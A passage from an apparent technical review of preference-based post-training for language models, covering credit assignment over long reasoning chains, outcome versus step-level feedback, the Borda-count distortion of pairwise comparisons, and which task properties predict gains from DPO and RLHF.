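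Neither kind of entropy shows whether a model will learn anything from a prompt. Sixteen different but equally good wedding toasts have high entropy and no reward variance. A model that gets a sum right half the time and otherwise makes the same mistake effectively gives only two answers, but its reward variance is the highest possible for a right-or-wrong score. To find out whether a prompt is useful for training, a developer has to sample several answers and check how much a competent judge's scores would differ.

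## How long the chain of reasoning is

A model's answers can also all get the same score because they are all wrong, which becomes more likely as a task takes more steps. The reasoning horizon is the number of dependent steps, meaning steps where a mistake in one spoils those that follow. For example, a slip early in a long division makes every later digit wrong.

Horizon is different from length in tokens. A wrong entry in a list of fifty capital cities doesn't affect the other entries, but a wrong line in a four-line proof invalidates the whole proof. Theoretical work often ignores this distinction. Pan and colleagues, for example, define the horizon as the maximum response length in tokens. Horizon is also different from the delay before anyone knows the outcome. A forecast of next year's wheat price may take one step of reasoning and a year to check, while a program can check a hundred-step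 calculation almost instantly.

### What one comparison reveals

When a long answer fails, the training method must identify which step to change. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A comparison between two answers has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information about the answers as a whole. DPO then raises or lowers the probability of all the steps in an answer together, including the good steps in a bad answer.

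Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. It then gets a ten-step answer right 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

| Steps | 90% per step: answer right | 90% per step: pairs with exactly one right answer | 99% per step: answer right | 99% per step: pairs with exactly one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18% | 99% | 2% |
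| 10 | 35% | 45% | 90% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 1 in 19,000 | 37% | 46% |

At a hundred steps and 90% accuracy per step, almost every pair contains two wrong answers. The evaluator still has to pick one, so the comparison mostly ranks wrong answers by qualities other than correctness, such as how clear they are or how far they get before going wrong. Ranking them by how far they get would be useful to learn from, but only if the evaluator can find the mistakes. The table also shows that the effect of the number of steps depends on the error rate. Comparing hundred-step answers at 99% accuracy per step is about as informative as comparing ten-step answers at 90%.

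Marking the first mistake gives the learner much more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. In the ten-step example, the verdict carries 0.93 bits on average, and the position of the first mistake carries 3.1. At a hundred steps, the verdict is almost always "wrong", so it carries only about 0.0004 bits, while the position carries 4.7. A wrong ten-step answer also contains 3.6 correct steps, on average, before its first mistake, and training that rejects the whole answer makes those steps less likely too.

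### Feedback on outcomes and on steps

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which averaged about six steps. One reward model was trained on these step labels, and others on whether the final answer was right. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy produced many candidates, then imitated the ones that a reward model or the answer key selected. A reward model also chose among 96 solutions at test time.

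| Starting point | What selected the training examples | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | Answer key | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | Reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SFT on human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

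In the last two rows, which are the fairest comparison, the step labels made no clear difference. However, both of those models had learned from human solutions, which are themselves a form of step-level supervision. The model that learned only from the answer key reached more of its right answers through faulty reasoning. The percentage of its right answers reached this way is imprecise. It falls to 2.1% if both annotators had to see the mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

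The reward models trained on outcome labels agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels themselves. So on problems of about six steps, a reward model could do much of the credit assignment without step labels, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the dataset.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on the harder MATH problems. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and fine-tuned reward models from GPT-4. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. The one trained on outcomes did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent exams and competitions, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model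 scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled test in which smaller models learned from identical solutions, labeled by a large reward model instead of people. Step labels produced better results than labels for whole solutions at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, arguing that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed adds little. In the main phase of their labeling, only 13% of the solutions reached the right answer, but labelers marked 74% of the steps they examined as correct.

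They attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one to the amount of data, since in their experiments a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback. The two studies also differ in base model and difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length. The exam results don't show a clear effect of length either. Step labels beat outcome labels by 18 points on calculus questions but by only 4 on competition problems, which were much harder for the models, though each set had fewer than 100 questions. The team also never trained a policy with these rewards, so the study shows that step labels produce better judges of long solutions but doesn't test whether training with those judges improves the solutions themselves.

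They observe that when a task has no answer key, a person judging whether a long solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway, so recording where it is takes little extra work. An ordinary comparison doesn't record the mistake's location.

### DPO on whole solutions and on single steps

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to preference training. GPT-4 or a person found the first faulty step in each wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The model then continued from the last good step until it reached the right answer, and the first step of that continuation became the preferred one. DPO compared only the preferred step and the faulty step, given the same correct beginning.

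With 5,000 pairs, DPO on whole solutions raised the MATH score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 54.8% to 55.0%, and DPO on single steps raised it to 55.8%. At 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with whole solutions and to 64.1% with single steps. The single-step method also used more information, because someone had to locate each mistake, whereas an answer key is enough to sort whole solutions into right and wrong. Its advantage of 0.8 to 1.6 points therefore reflects the extra information about where mistakes occurred as well as the shorter stretch of reasoning being judged.

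*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and added a method that weights every step. The table shows the change in MATH score, in points.

| Starting model | Score before | DPO on whole solutions | DPO on the first faulty step | DPO with all steps weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | −3.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
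| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | −9.2 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | −33.9 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

This is weaker evidence that long solutions defeat ordinary DPO than it first appears. The Qwen2 model also fell from 88.3% to 27.3% on GSM8K, where solutions are short, so something other than solution length must have hurt it. The same starting model improved slightly with whole-solution DPO in Lai and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different preference pairs and probably different penalties for moving away from the reference model, since β was 0.4 in one team's step-level training and 0.05 in the other's.

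The method in the last column needs no step labels. A reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer, and every step of a successful solution counts as correct. DPO then gives more weight to the high-scoring steps of the preferred solution and the low-scoring steps of the rejected one. The step scores come entirely from final answers, which suggests that the weakness lies in how ordinary DPO uses its information. The gains were larger for the Mistral and Llama models, but these gains may partly reflect the knowledge of the stronger Qwen2 model, from which the reward model was built.

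DPO has another weakness that could explain poor results on reasoning. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), theoretical work shows that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. This can make a third answer more likely, which may be worse than either. To counter this, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred solution. Its pairs consist of whole solutions, judged only by whether the final answer is correct, and the model generates new ones in each round. The paper reports large improvements on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

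Olmo 3 is further evidence that whole-answer comparisons can teach long reasoning. DPO on complete answers raised the AIME scores of both Think models, which write long reasoning traces. Comparing single steps seems to help in some settings, but the published gains over a working version of ordinary DPO are only one or two points.

### Conversations with several turns

In most preference datasets, labelers compare two replies to the same conversation, so each comparison covers one turn. A reply can win that comparison and still make the rest of the conversation worse. For example, a tutor who gives away the solution may please a student now but leave them unable to do the next exercise. To capture such effects, labelers have to compare whole conversations, and each label then covers many turns. If two ten-turn conversations differ in quality only because of the third turn, training on that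 comparison still rewards or penalizes the other nine.

Conversations bring a further difficulty because the user writes half of the text. One conversation may go better than another because its user asked a clearer follow-up question. The equation behind DPO assumes that the policy controls the whole answer, but a policy cannot directly make a helpful user reply more likely, as it can with its own words. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyze DPO over many steps on the assumption that each action has a predictable result, which is true of adding a word to a proof but not of asking a person a question.

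The same approach works for agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions such as searching or clicking. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) lists preferences between complete runs as one way agents can learn from successes and failures. However, most of the recent work it describes uses reinforcement learning with rewards and studies how to divide credit for a run among its actions.

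### Long agent tasks

In its usual form, GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit. If an agent finds the right product in an online shop but orders the wrong size, GRPO discourages all its actions, including the successful search. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this to a lack of samples, since the final reward of one run provides only one noisy estimate of how good each action was.

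Comparing different actions taken from the same situation shows more precisely how much each action contributed, but it adds noise because later actions also affect the result. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for the estimate from this comparison in each situation, based on how much of the variation in results comes from the action itself. If the action accounts for a fifth of the variation, the estimate gets a weight of roughly 0.2. With three base models, this consistently improved on other methods in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld).

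*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines credit for the whole run with credit for each step, and sets the balance by how low a probability the model gave its own response. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop. In both studies, combining the two kinds of credit gave the best results. These results show that how credit is assigned matters for agents, but the environments score the runs automatically, so the results don't measure how well training on human comparisons would work.

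Credit for whole runs gives no signal if every run fails, as in the hundred-step example. When no run in a group succeeds, *TRCA* (2026) relies mainly on step-level rewards, which can still distinguish a run that nearly finished from one that failed at the start.

Outcome feedback can also teach a judge to find mistakes in long agent runs, though less well than in mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models received a reward only for a correct verdict on the whole run. They still improved at identifying the first mistake, by 2.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without a reasoning trace, and by 5.4 and 4.5 points for reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper attributes the smaller gains on agent tasks to the way agents fail. A proof usually fails at an invalid line, but an agent may fail because it never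 opened the relevant file, which leaves no wrong step to identify.

### Whether learning needs feedback on steps

Theory gives conflicting answers at first sight. Jia and colleagues prove that, if the training data covers the relevant situations well, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. Suppose a reward model learns from n runs, each with a single total score. For any policy π, its error in estimating how well π performs is at most a constant times

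$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the horizon, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which π visits some situation and takes some action there more often than the policy that produced the data. A similar bound holds for comparisons between runs.

The proof depends on different runs passing through the same situations. If many runs reach the same situation and then continue in different ways, their total scores separate the value of the earlier steps from the value of the later ones. Even so, if coverage stays the same, increasing the horizon from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the number of runs the guarantee requires by 1,000.

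Coverage is also much harder to achieve in text. Suppose a game has H rounds with two possible moves in each. The data comes from random play, and the best policy always makes the right move. If only the round number matters, random play makes the right move half the time in every round, and C is 2 however long the game lasts. If the situation includes every earlier move, random play produces the best sequence once in 2ᴴ games, so C is 1,024 for ten rounds and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The second case applies to a language model that adds one token at a time, because each partial answer contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their bounds for DPO improve most on earlier ones in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same situation.

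Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that deep reasoning falls outside their result and proves a limit in the other direction. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so information about an early step shrinks by a factor η per step on its way to the outcome. Beyond a certain distance, the number of outcomes needed to judge the step grows exponentially. Emadi's simplified figures for that distance follow the formula

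$$H_{\mathrm{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\,\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

where n is the number of observed outcomes and Δ² is the strength of the signal. With 10,000 outcomes, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the critical horizon is 47 steps. Ten times as many outcomes would extend it by only about 14. Sampling several continuations from the same point helps little if their results are correlated, since at a correlation of 0.1 no number of them is worth more than ten independent ones. Emadi's remedy is to check intermediate steps, at even intervals if all the steps blur the signal equally.

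Part of the conflict disappears because the two results answer different questions. Emadi asks whether a learner can tell that a particular early step was bad, and Jia and colleagues ask whether it can find a policy with good outcomes. If later steps erase the effect of an early one, the learner can't judge that step, but misjudging it also does little harm to the outcome. Feedback on steps remains important when people care about the reasoning itself, as a teacher would, or when success is so rare that outcomes hardly vary. The assumption that later steps blur the effect of earlier ones also fits some mistakes better than others, since an uncorrected sign error does not fade over the next forty lines. Emadi tested the predictions on simulated chains and on GSM8K, whose short solutions provide little evidence about reasoning over hundreds of steps.

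Emadi's point about combining step scores applies more widely. A process with 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, gets 99 steps right on average but gets every step right only 37% of the time. A reward that adds up step scores therefore favors solutions that are mostly correct. Suppose a reward model gives nine steps of a ten-step solution a 99% chance of being right and the remaining step a 5% chance, and gives each step of another ten-step solution an 85% chance. The first solution has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.85, but only a 5% chance of being entirely right, against 20% for the second. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the step probabilities, but Xu, Mao and colleagues averaged them when choosing their preference pairs.

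Outcome feedback can fail even when the horizon is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the number of outcomes a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on. Feedback after each step makes the same problem easy. For problems where good coverage is possible, the paper gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes or comparisons. The algorithm has to fit the reward and the value of each action together, because a learner that first fits a reward model and then explores according to it can get stuck where it collects no useful data. Ordinary RLHF follows a similar two-stage plan.

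### Long solutions with a program as the judge

The best objection to the horizon explanation is that models have learned to write long solutions from final answers alone when a program checks them. In Olmo 3, training with verifiable rewards more than doubled the larger Instruct model's AIME 2025 score, and the larger Think model, whose traces are much longer, was still improving when this training ended. A program's right-or-wrong verdict, like a comparison, carries at most one bit about the whole answer, so length alone cannot be the obstacle.

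The number of dependent steps also overstates the difficulty for a model that checks its own work. If the model makes a mistake in 10% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, it gets 99% of steps right and completes a hundred steps correctly 37% of the time instead of almost never. Automatic grading of only the final answer rewards this habit, but a person reading the solution may dislike the backtracking.

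A program can also turn outcomes into step-level feedback. Starting from each partial solution, the model writes several endings, and the program counts how many reach the right answer. If 60% succeed after the third step and 20% after the fourth, the fourth step was probably a mistake. Jia and colleagues prove that if each step's reward is this change in the expected outcome, the policy that maximizes the reward is also best for the original task. Using the chance of success as the reward, without subtracting its value before the step, can lead to a worse policy.

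This method needs far more judgements than people can supply. Judging eight endings from each of ten steps takes 80 judgements for one solution. A program can make them in seconds, but a person who took ten minutes over each, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study did, would need more than 13 hours. Even automatic checking is only useful if some attempts succeed. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, a program would have to check about 38,000 attempts at a hundred-step solution, on average, to find the first correct one.

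## What comparisons leave out: the size of a difference

When a program marks answers right or wrong, averaging its verdicts over many problems gives the model's success rate. Averaging human comparisons instead gives the share of problems on which one way of answering beats another, regardless of the margin. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that this helps explain why preference training has improved reasoning less than verifiable rewards have. Their explanation would hold even with a perfect judge, unlimited comparisons and easy credit assignment.

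### Good everywhere, best nowhere

Suppose a model has three strategies for answering and faces three queries. The table shows what each strategy's answer is worth.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total worth | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

A strategy gets two points for the best answer to a query, one for the second best and none for the worst. Strategy C has the highest total worth but never gives the best answer. Strategy A narrowly beats C on two queries and loses badly on the third, but it loses no more points for the bad loss than it would for a narrow one. In this example the model cannot distinguish between the queries, so training must choose one strategy for all of them. If training chooses the strategy with the most points, it chooses A.

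Counting the comparisons differently would not help, because every comparison would come out the same if C's answers were worth 0.1 each instead of 0.9. C's total would then be 0.3, and A would be the right choice.

The points system is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. Zhao and colleagues treat each query as a voter and each strategy as a candidate. The connection with RLHF is exact under idealized conditions, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose the developer knows how often each answer beats every other, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero then gives

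$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

where z is a randomly chosen rival. The left side is the Borda score of answer y, its chance of beating a random rival. The right side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues also note that the Borda count tends to favour compromises, so the example is less typical than it looks. C loses because one rival beats it on most queries. If there were three specialist strategies, each best on a different query, C would come second every time and win. With three points for first place and two for second, C would get six points, and the specialists would get four each if they shared the lower places evenly.

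The outcome also depends on which answers the developer compares. Adding two slightly worse copies of C to the original example gives C nine points and A eight. Near-copies are common in preference data because language models often phrase the same answer in several ways.

### How large the loss can be

To generalize the example, Zhao and colleagues describe a pretrained model as a fixed set S of strategies and a rule for choosing among them. The rule sorts queries into a limited number of internal categories and picks a strategy for each category, possibly at random. Fine-tuning can change the rule but cannot add strategies. For any such model, and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, they prove that there is some way of valuing the answers for which

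$$\frac{\text{average worth under the best possible rule}}{\text{average worth after preference training}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{|S|}$$

where c is a constant. Voting theorists call this ratio the distortion.

A case with 100 strategies shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the queries fall into ten equal groups that the model cannot tell apart, and a different strategy ranks first in each. Whatever the algorithm does, at least one of these ten strategies gets no more than 10% of the probability. Suppose that strategy is worth 1 in the group where it ranks first, and the others are worth almost nothing there, while every strategy is worth about 0.01 in the other nine groups. These values fit the same rankings. Always using that strategy would give an average worth of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The trained model gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. The first figure is nearly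 six times the second. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 50.

This is a worst case, because the proof uses the values that hurt the algorithm most. The theorem does not estimate the loss on ordinary tasks, and there is no agreed way to count a real model's strategies. Having many strategies also does not necessarily mean a large loss. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies voters who value candidates by adding up weighted features, and gives bounds that depend on the number of features instead of the number of candidates.

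The theorem assumes that the model cannot pick the best strategy for every query. If it could, comparisons would be enough. In the three-query example, it would use A on the first two queries and B on the third, for a total of 3 against C's 2.7. The loss should therefore shrink as a model gets better at recognizing the type of query.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured a similar effect using human ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used the ratings to measure the loss. When everyone got the same mix of coffees, the worst-off group could have done 1.28 times as well with the best mix for that group. A policy that used group membership reduced the factor to 1.08. Both losses are much smaller than the worst cases in the theorem.

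### When noisy judges are more informative

The theorem also assumes that the judge always picks the better answer, and perfect judgement makes the problem worse here. If choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values in the first table as scores, the judge prefers A to C 52% of the time on each of the first two queries, but C to A 71% of the time on the third. C then wins 55% of its comparisons with A overall, so training favours C, the right strategy.

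If the judge were 20 times as sensitive to differences, A would win 88% of the time on the first two queries and almost never on the third, or 59% of the time overall. Replacing individual choices with majority votes causes a similar problem, because a 52% majority and an 88% majority produce the same label.

With enough repeated judgements of each pair, a developer could work out the values themselves from the odds, up to a constant. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that this would eliminate the loss if all the choices came from one set of values. Some loss is unavoidable when the choices come from users with different values. If each user makes one comparison, values lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how sensitive choices are to differences in value, the worst-case distortion of any method is at least

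$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is 1.08 at η = 1 and 5.0 at η = 10.

Gölz and colleagues also found that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η under a KL limit. In a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model tends to give. Without this mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate. Both papers concern disagreement between users, whereas the problem Zhao and colleagues describe arises even when everyone agrees.

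In practice, how often people choose one answer over another probably doesn't show how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the choice rates are about the same in these two cases, although the stakes are very different. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so a developer cannot measure how often people would choose each answer.

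Other kinds of noise reveal none of the missing information. Suppose people choose each answer in proportion to its worth. If one query has answers worth 1 and 0.5, and another has answers worth 0.01 and 0.005, people prefer the better answer two thirds of the time in both cases. The comparisons therefore don't show that the first query matters 100 times as much. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this kind of noise the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

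### Would annotators penalize backtracking?

Reasoning models often backtrack, or go back over their work. This can correct the answer to a hard problem, but it only lengthens the answer to an easy one. Zhao and colleagues therefore see backtracking as a strategy like C, slightly worse than a direct answer on many questions and much better on some. They examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning on ten problems and found that most of its backtracking was unnecessary. They take this as a sign that the model cannot predict when backtracking will help.

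They then tested how an annotator might react. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each of 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles. The team selected two correct answers to a question, one that backtracked and one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for the annotator, chose between them. The team gave it either instructions close to those Ouyang and colleagues gave their labelers or a simple request to pick the better answer.

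Each comparison paired the shortest answer without backtracking with either the longest or the shortest answer that backtracked. The table shows how often the answer without backtracking was preferred.

| Questions | Instructions | Against the longest backtracking answer | Against the shortest backtracking answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Detailed | 78% | 72% |
| MATH | Brief | 94% | 78% |
| LiveBench | Detailed | 52% | 56% |
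| LiveBench | Brief | 70% | 70% |

On MATH, the preference is clear in every version, so it is probably not just a preference for short answers. On LiveBench with detailed instructions, the judge chose the direct answer in 52% of pairs and the longest backtracking answer in 41%. With at most 50 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

No human judged these answers, and the team did not train a model on the preferences. Both answers in each pair were always correct, so the test measures the disadvantage of backtracking when it is unnecessary, but not its benefit when the direct answer is wrong.

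Pairs that differ in correctness and pairs that differ only in length both affect training. Suppose a direct answer is right on 60% of problems, and an answer with backtracking is right on those and another 30%. A judge who prefers correct answers to wrong ones, prefers the shorter of two correct answers, and has no preference between two wrong ones will choose the direct answer on 60% of problems and the backtracking answer on 30%. The comparisons then favour the less accurate strategy. On harder problems, where the direct answer is right 30% of the time and backtracking solves another 40%, the same judge chooses backtracking more often. If this explanation is right, preference training should suppress backtracking mainly when the training problems are easy for the model.

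The penalty may also depend on whether the judge scores the reasoning or only the final reply. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason at length before replying, but gave only the final reply to a reward model based on human preferences. These models scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models trained in the same way without the reasoning. One model, based on Llama 3.1, began to list the constraints on its answer and revise its plans, and its reasoning grew longer. When the judge scores only the final reply, a response that backtracks on an easy question ties with a direct one that gives the same reply, instead of losing to it. The experiments were mainly on chat, so they don't show how much hiding the reasoning would help on mathematics.

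Olmo 3's Think models gained on mathematics from DPO, but the preferred answer in each pair came from a larger model, so no judge could penalize detours in the reasoning. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that stronger models rarely backtracked in a navigation test that let them undo their moves. The paper suggests that RLHF and instruction tuning cause this, but it does not test the explanation. One of those models, Olmo 3.1 32B, was also trained with verifiable rewards, so its behavior is weak evidence that preference training in particular is the cause.

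### Recording how much better an answer is

As one remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose having labelers call a tie unless one answer is clearly better. If labelers treat differences of up to 0.1 as ties in the three-query example, C ties with A on the first two queries and with B on the third. Splitting the points for tied places gives C 4.5 points, A 3 and B 1.5, so C wins. But coarser labels hide real improvements, so they suit tasks where an answer mostly either works or fails.

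Developers can also tell annotators not to penalize backtracking, even when it is unnecessary. In the test on MATH, the detailed version of the instructions reduced the preference for direct answers. But developers have to know which strategies to protect, and reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it can discover useful strategies nobody specified.

Numerical scores are a more general solution, and a few may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result in which adding some scores to the rankings keeps the distortion below a fixed bound for any number of candidates. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

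Whitfill and Slocum tried this with people. Five labelers looked at more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. No money changed hands, and the labelers estimated that the question added 6% to 10% to the time per pair. Whitfill and Slocum then changed the DPO loss so that the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards has to match the stated amount, w:

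$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

In a small test, labelers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and each method predicted the choice from feedback on the individual prompts. In 90.3% of cases, the version with amounts picked a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. Comparisons alone were therefore usually enough in this test, although the paper's impossibility proof shows that they can fail.

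Whitfill and Slocum also used the real labels to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Gives the preferred answer where the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Gives the preferred answer where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
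| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using the size of each difference barely changed how often the model gave the preferred answer, but it shifted the model's successes towards pairs with larger differences. The theory predicts this, though the gains are modest and none of the tests isolated multi-step reasoning.

UltraFeedback's scores already show how far apart two answers are, but ordinary DPO uses only which score is higher. Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) estimates preference strength from signals of this kind more accurately than a method that uses only the choices.

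Many newer datasets also record whether an answer is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on these grades by learning how large a gap in reward separates one grade from the next. On new pairs, its predictions fall within one grade of the human label about 85% of the time. But "much better" can mean a clearer layout on one prompt and a corrected drug dose on another. Whitfill and Slocum asked about money because a dollar amount means the same thing on both prompts.

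## Whether the four properties predict success separately

Long division and a wedding toast differ in checkability, the number of good answers and the number of dependent steps. If preference training improves toasts more than division, any of these differences could be the reason. Spangher and colleagues measured one such overlap and found that tasks where written criteria missed more of people's preferences also tended to be tasks where programs missed more of them. The correlation was 0.63, and humor was the exception.

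The table rates twelve tasks on the four properties. A dagger marks ratings that are judgements, while the others follow from a published measurement or from how the benchmark works. The second column describes human evaluators with limited time. The last column gives the change from the model before preference training.

| Task | Evaluators pick the better answer | Checkable | Good answers | Dependent steps | Measured result |
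|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing short posts | Reliably† | Partly† | Several† | Few† | Large gain, human judges |
| Open-ended chat | Fairly often | Little† | Many† | Few† | Gain in nine recent models, model as judge |
| Refusing harmful requests | Fairly often | Partly† | Several† | Few† | −34 to +1 points, depending on the dataset |
| Translation | Reliably† | Partly† | Several† | Few† | Loss in one early model |
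| Factual recall | Rarely without a source† | Fully | One | Few† | −2 to +5 points |
| School mathematics | Reliably† | Fully | One | About six | +7 points with PPO |
| Competitive programming | Fairly often | Fully | Few† | Many† | −1 to +14 points |
| Questions on long documents | Little better than chance | Fully | One | Several† | No gain at first, large gain in a rerun with the full text |
| Fiction | Reliably† | Little | Many† | Several† | Gain, human judges |
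| Jokes | Fairly often† | Little by program | Many† | Few† | No gain over SFT |
| Clinical exam questions | Reliably, if physicians† | Fully | One | Several† | +7 to +8 points |
| Multi-step agent work | Rarely† | Partly† | Several† | Many† | Hardly measured |

The less checkable tasks have more good answers. The five fully checkable tasks have one or a few, the three that programs can barely check have many, and the other four have several, so comparing these twelve tasks cannot separate the effects of the two properties. Neither property predicts which tasks improved, since tasks at both ends of each range did, and the number of steps doesn't predict it either.

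Of the four properties, evaluator expertise best matches the results. Four of the five tasks with reliable evaluators improved, while chat was the only one of the other seven to improve consistently. But all five "reliable" ratings are judgements, and knowing the results may have influenced them. The evaluators in the second column also often played no part in the training. For example, the gain in school mathematics came from training on a language model's scores, and the labels for the clinical questions came from an answer key.

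### Tasks that separate the explanations

Formal proofs, jokes and factual questions break the usual pairings. The next table shows what each property would predict for preference training on them.

| Task | Evaluator expertise | Checkability | Number of good answers | Number of steps | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning, labels from a checker | Gain | Gain | No clear prediction | Little gain | A few points from DPO |
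| Jokes | Some gain | Little gain | Gain, but less variety | Gain | None over SFT |
| Factual recall, labels from an answer key | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | About one point from DPO |

A formal proof can be very long and still fully checkable. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the proof language Lean, which checks each step as well as the whole proof. Invalid steps can therefore be located even in a long proof, although a valid step may still not help complete it. *CuDIP* (2025) applies DPO to proofs in the same language. The gain from DPO in *Sequent-Prover*, on a different kind of formal reasoning, shows that DPO can help when a program checks the conclusion, but it is too small to favor either explanation strongly.

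Jokes are the opposite case, short but hard for a program to check. In *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), two large models wrote 24 jokes per prompt in six comic styles, and a third model ranked them. A 7-billion-parameter model learned from the top ten by SFT, then from pairs of high- and low-ranked jokes by DPO. On 400 new prompts, the SFT version scored 1128 on an Elo-type scale and the DPO version 1124, practically a tie.

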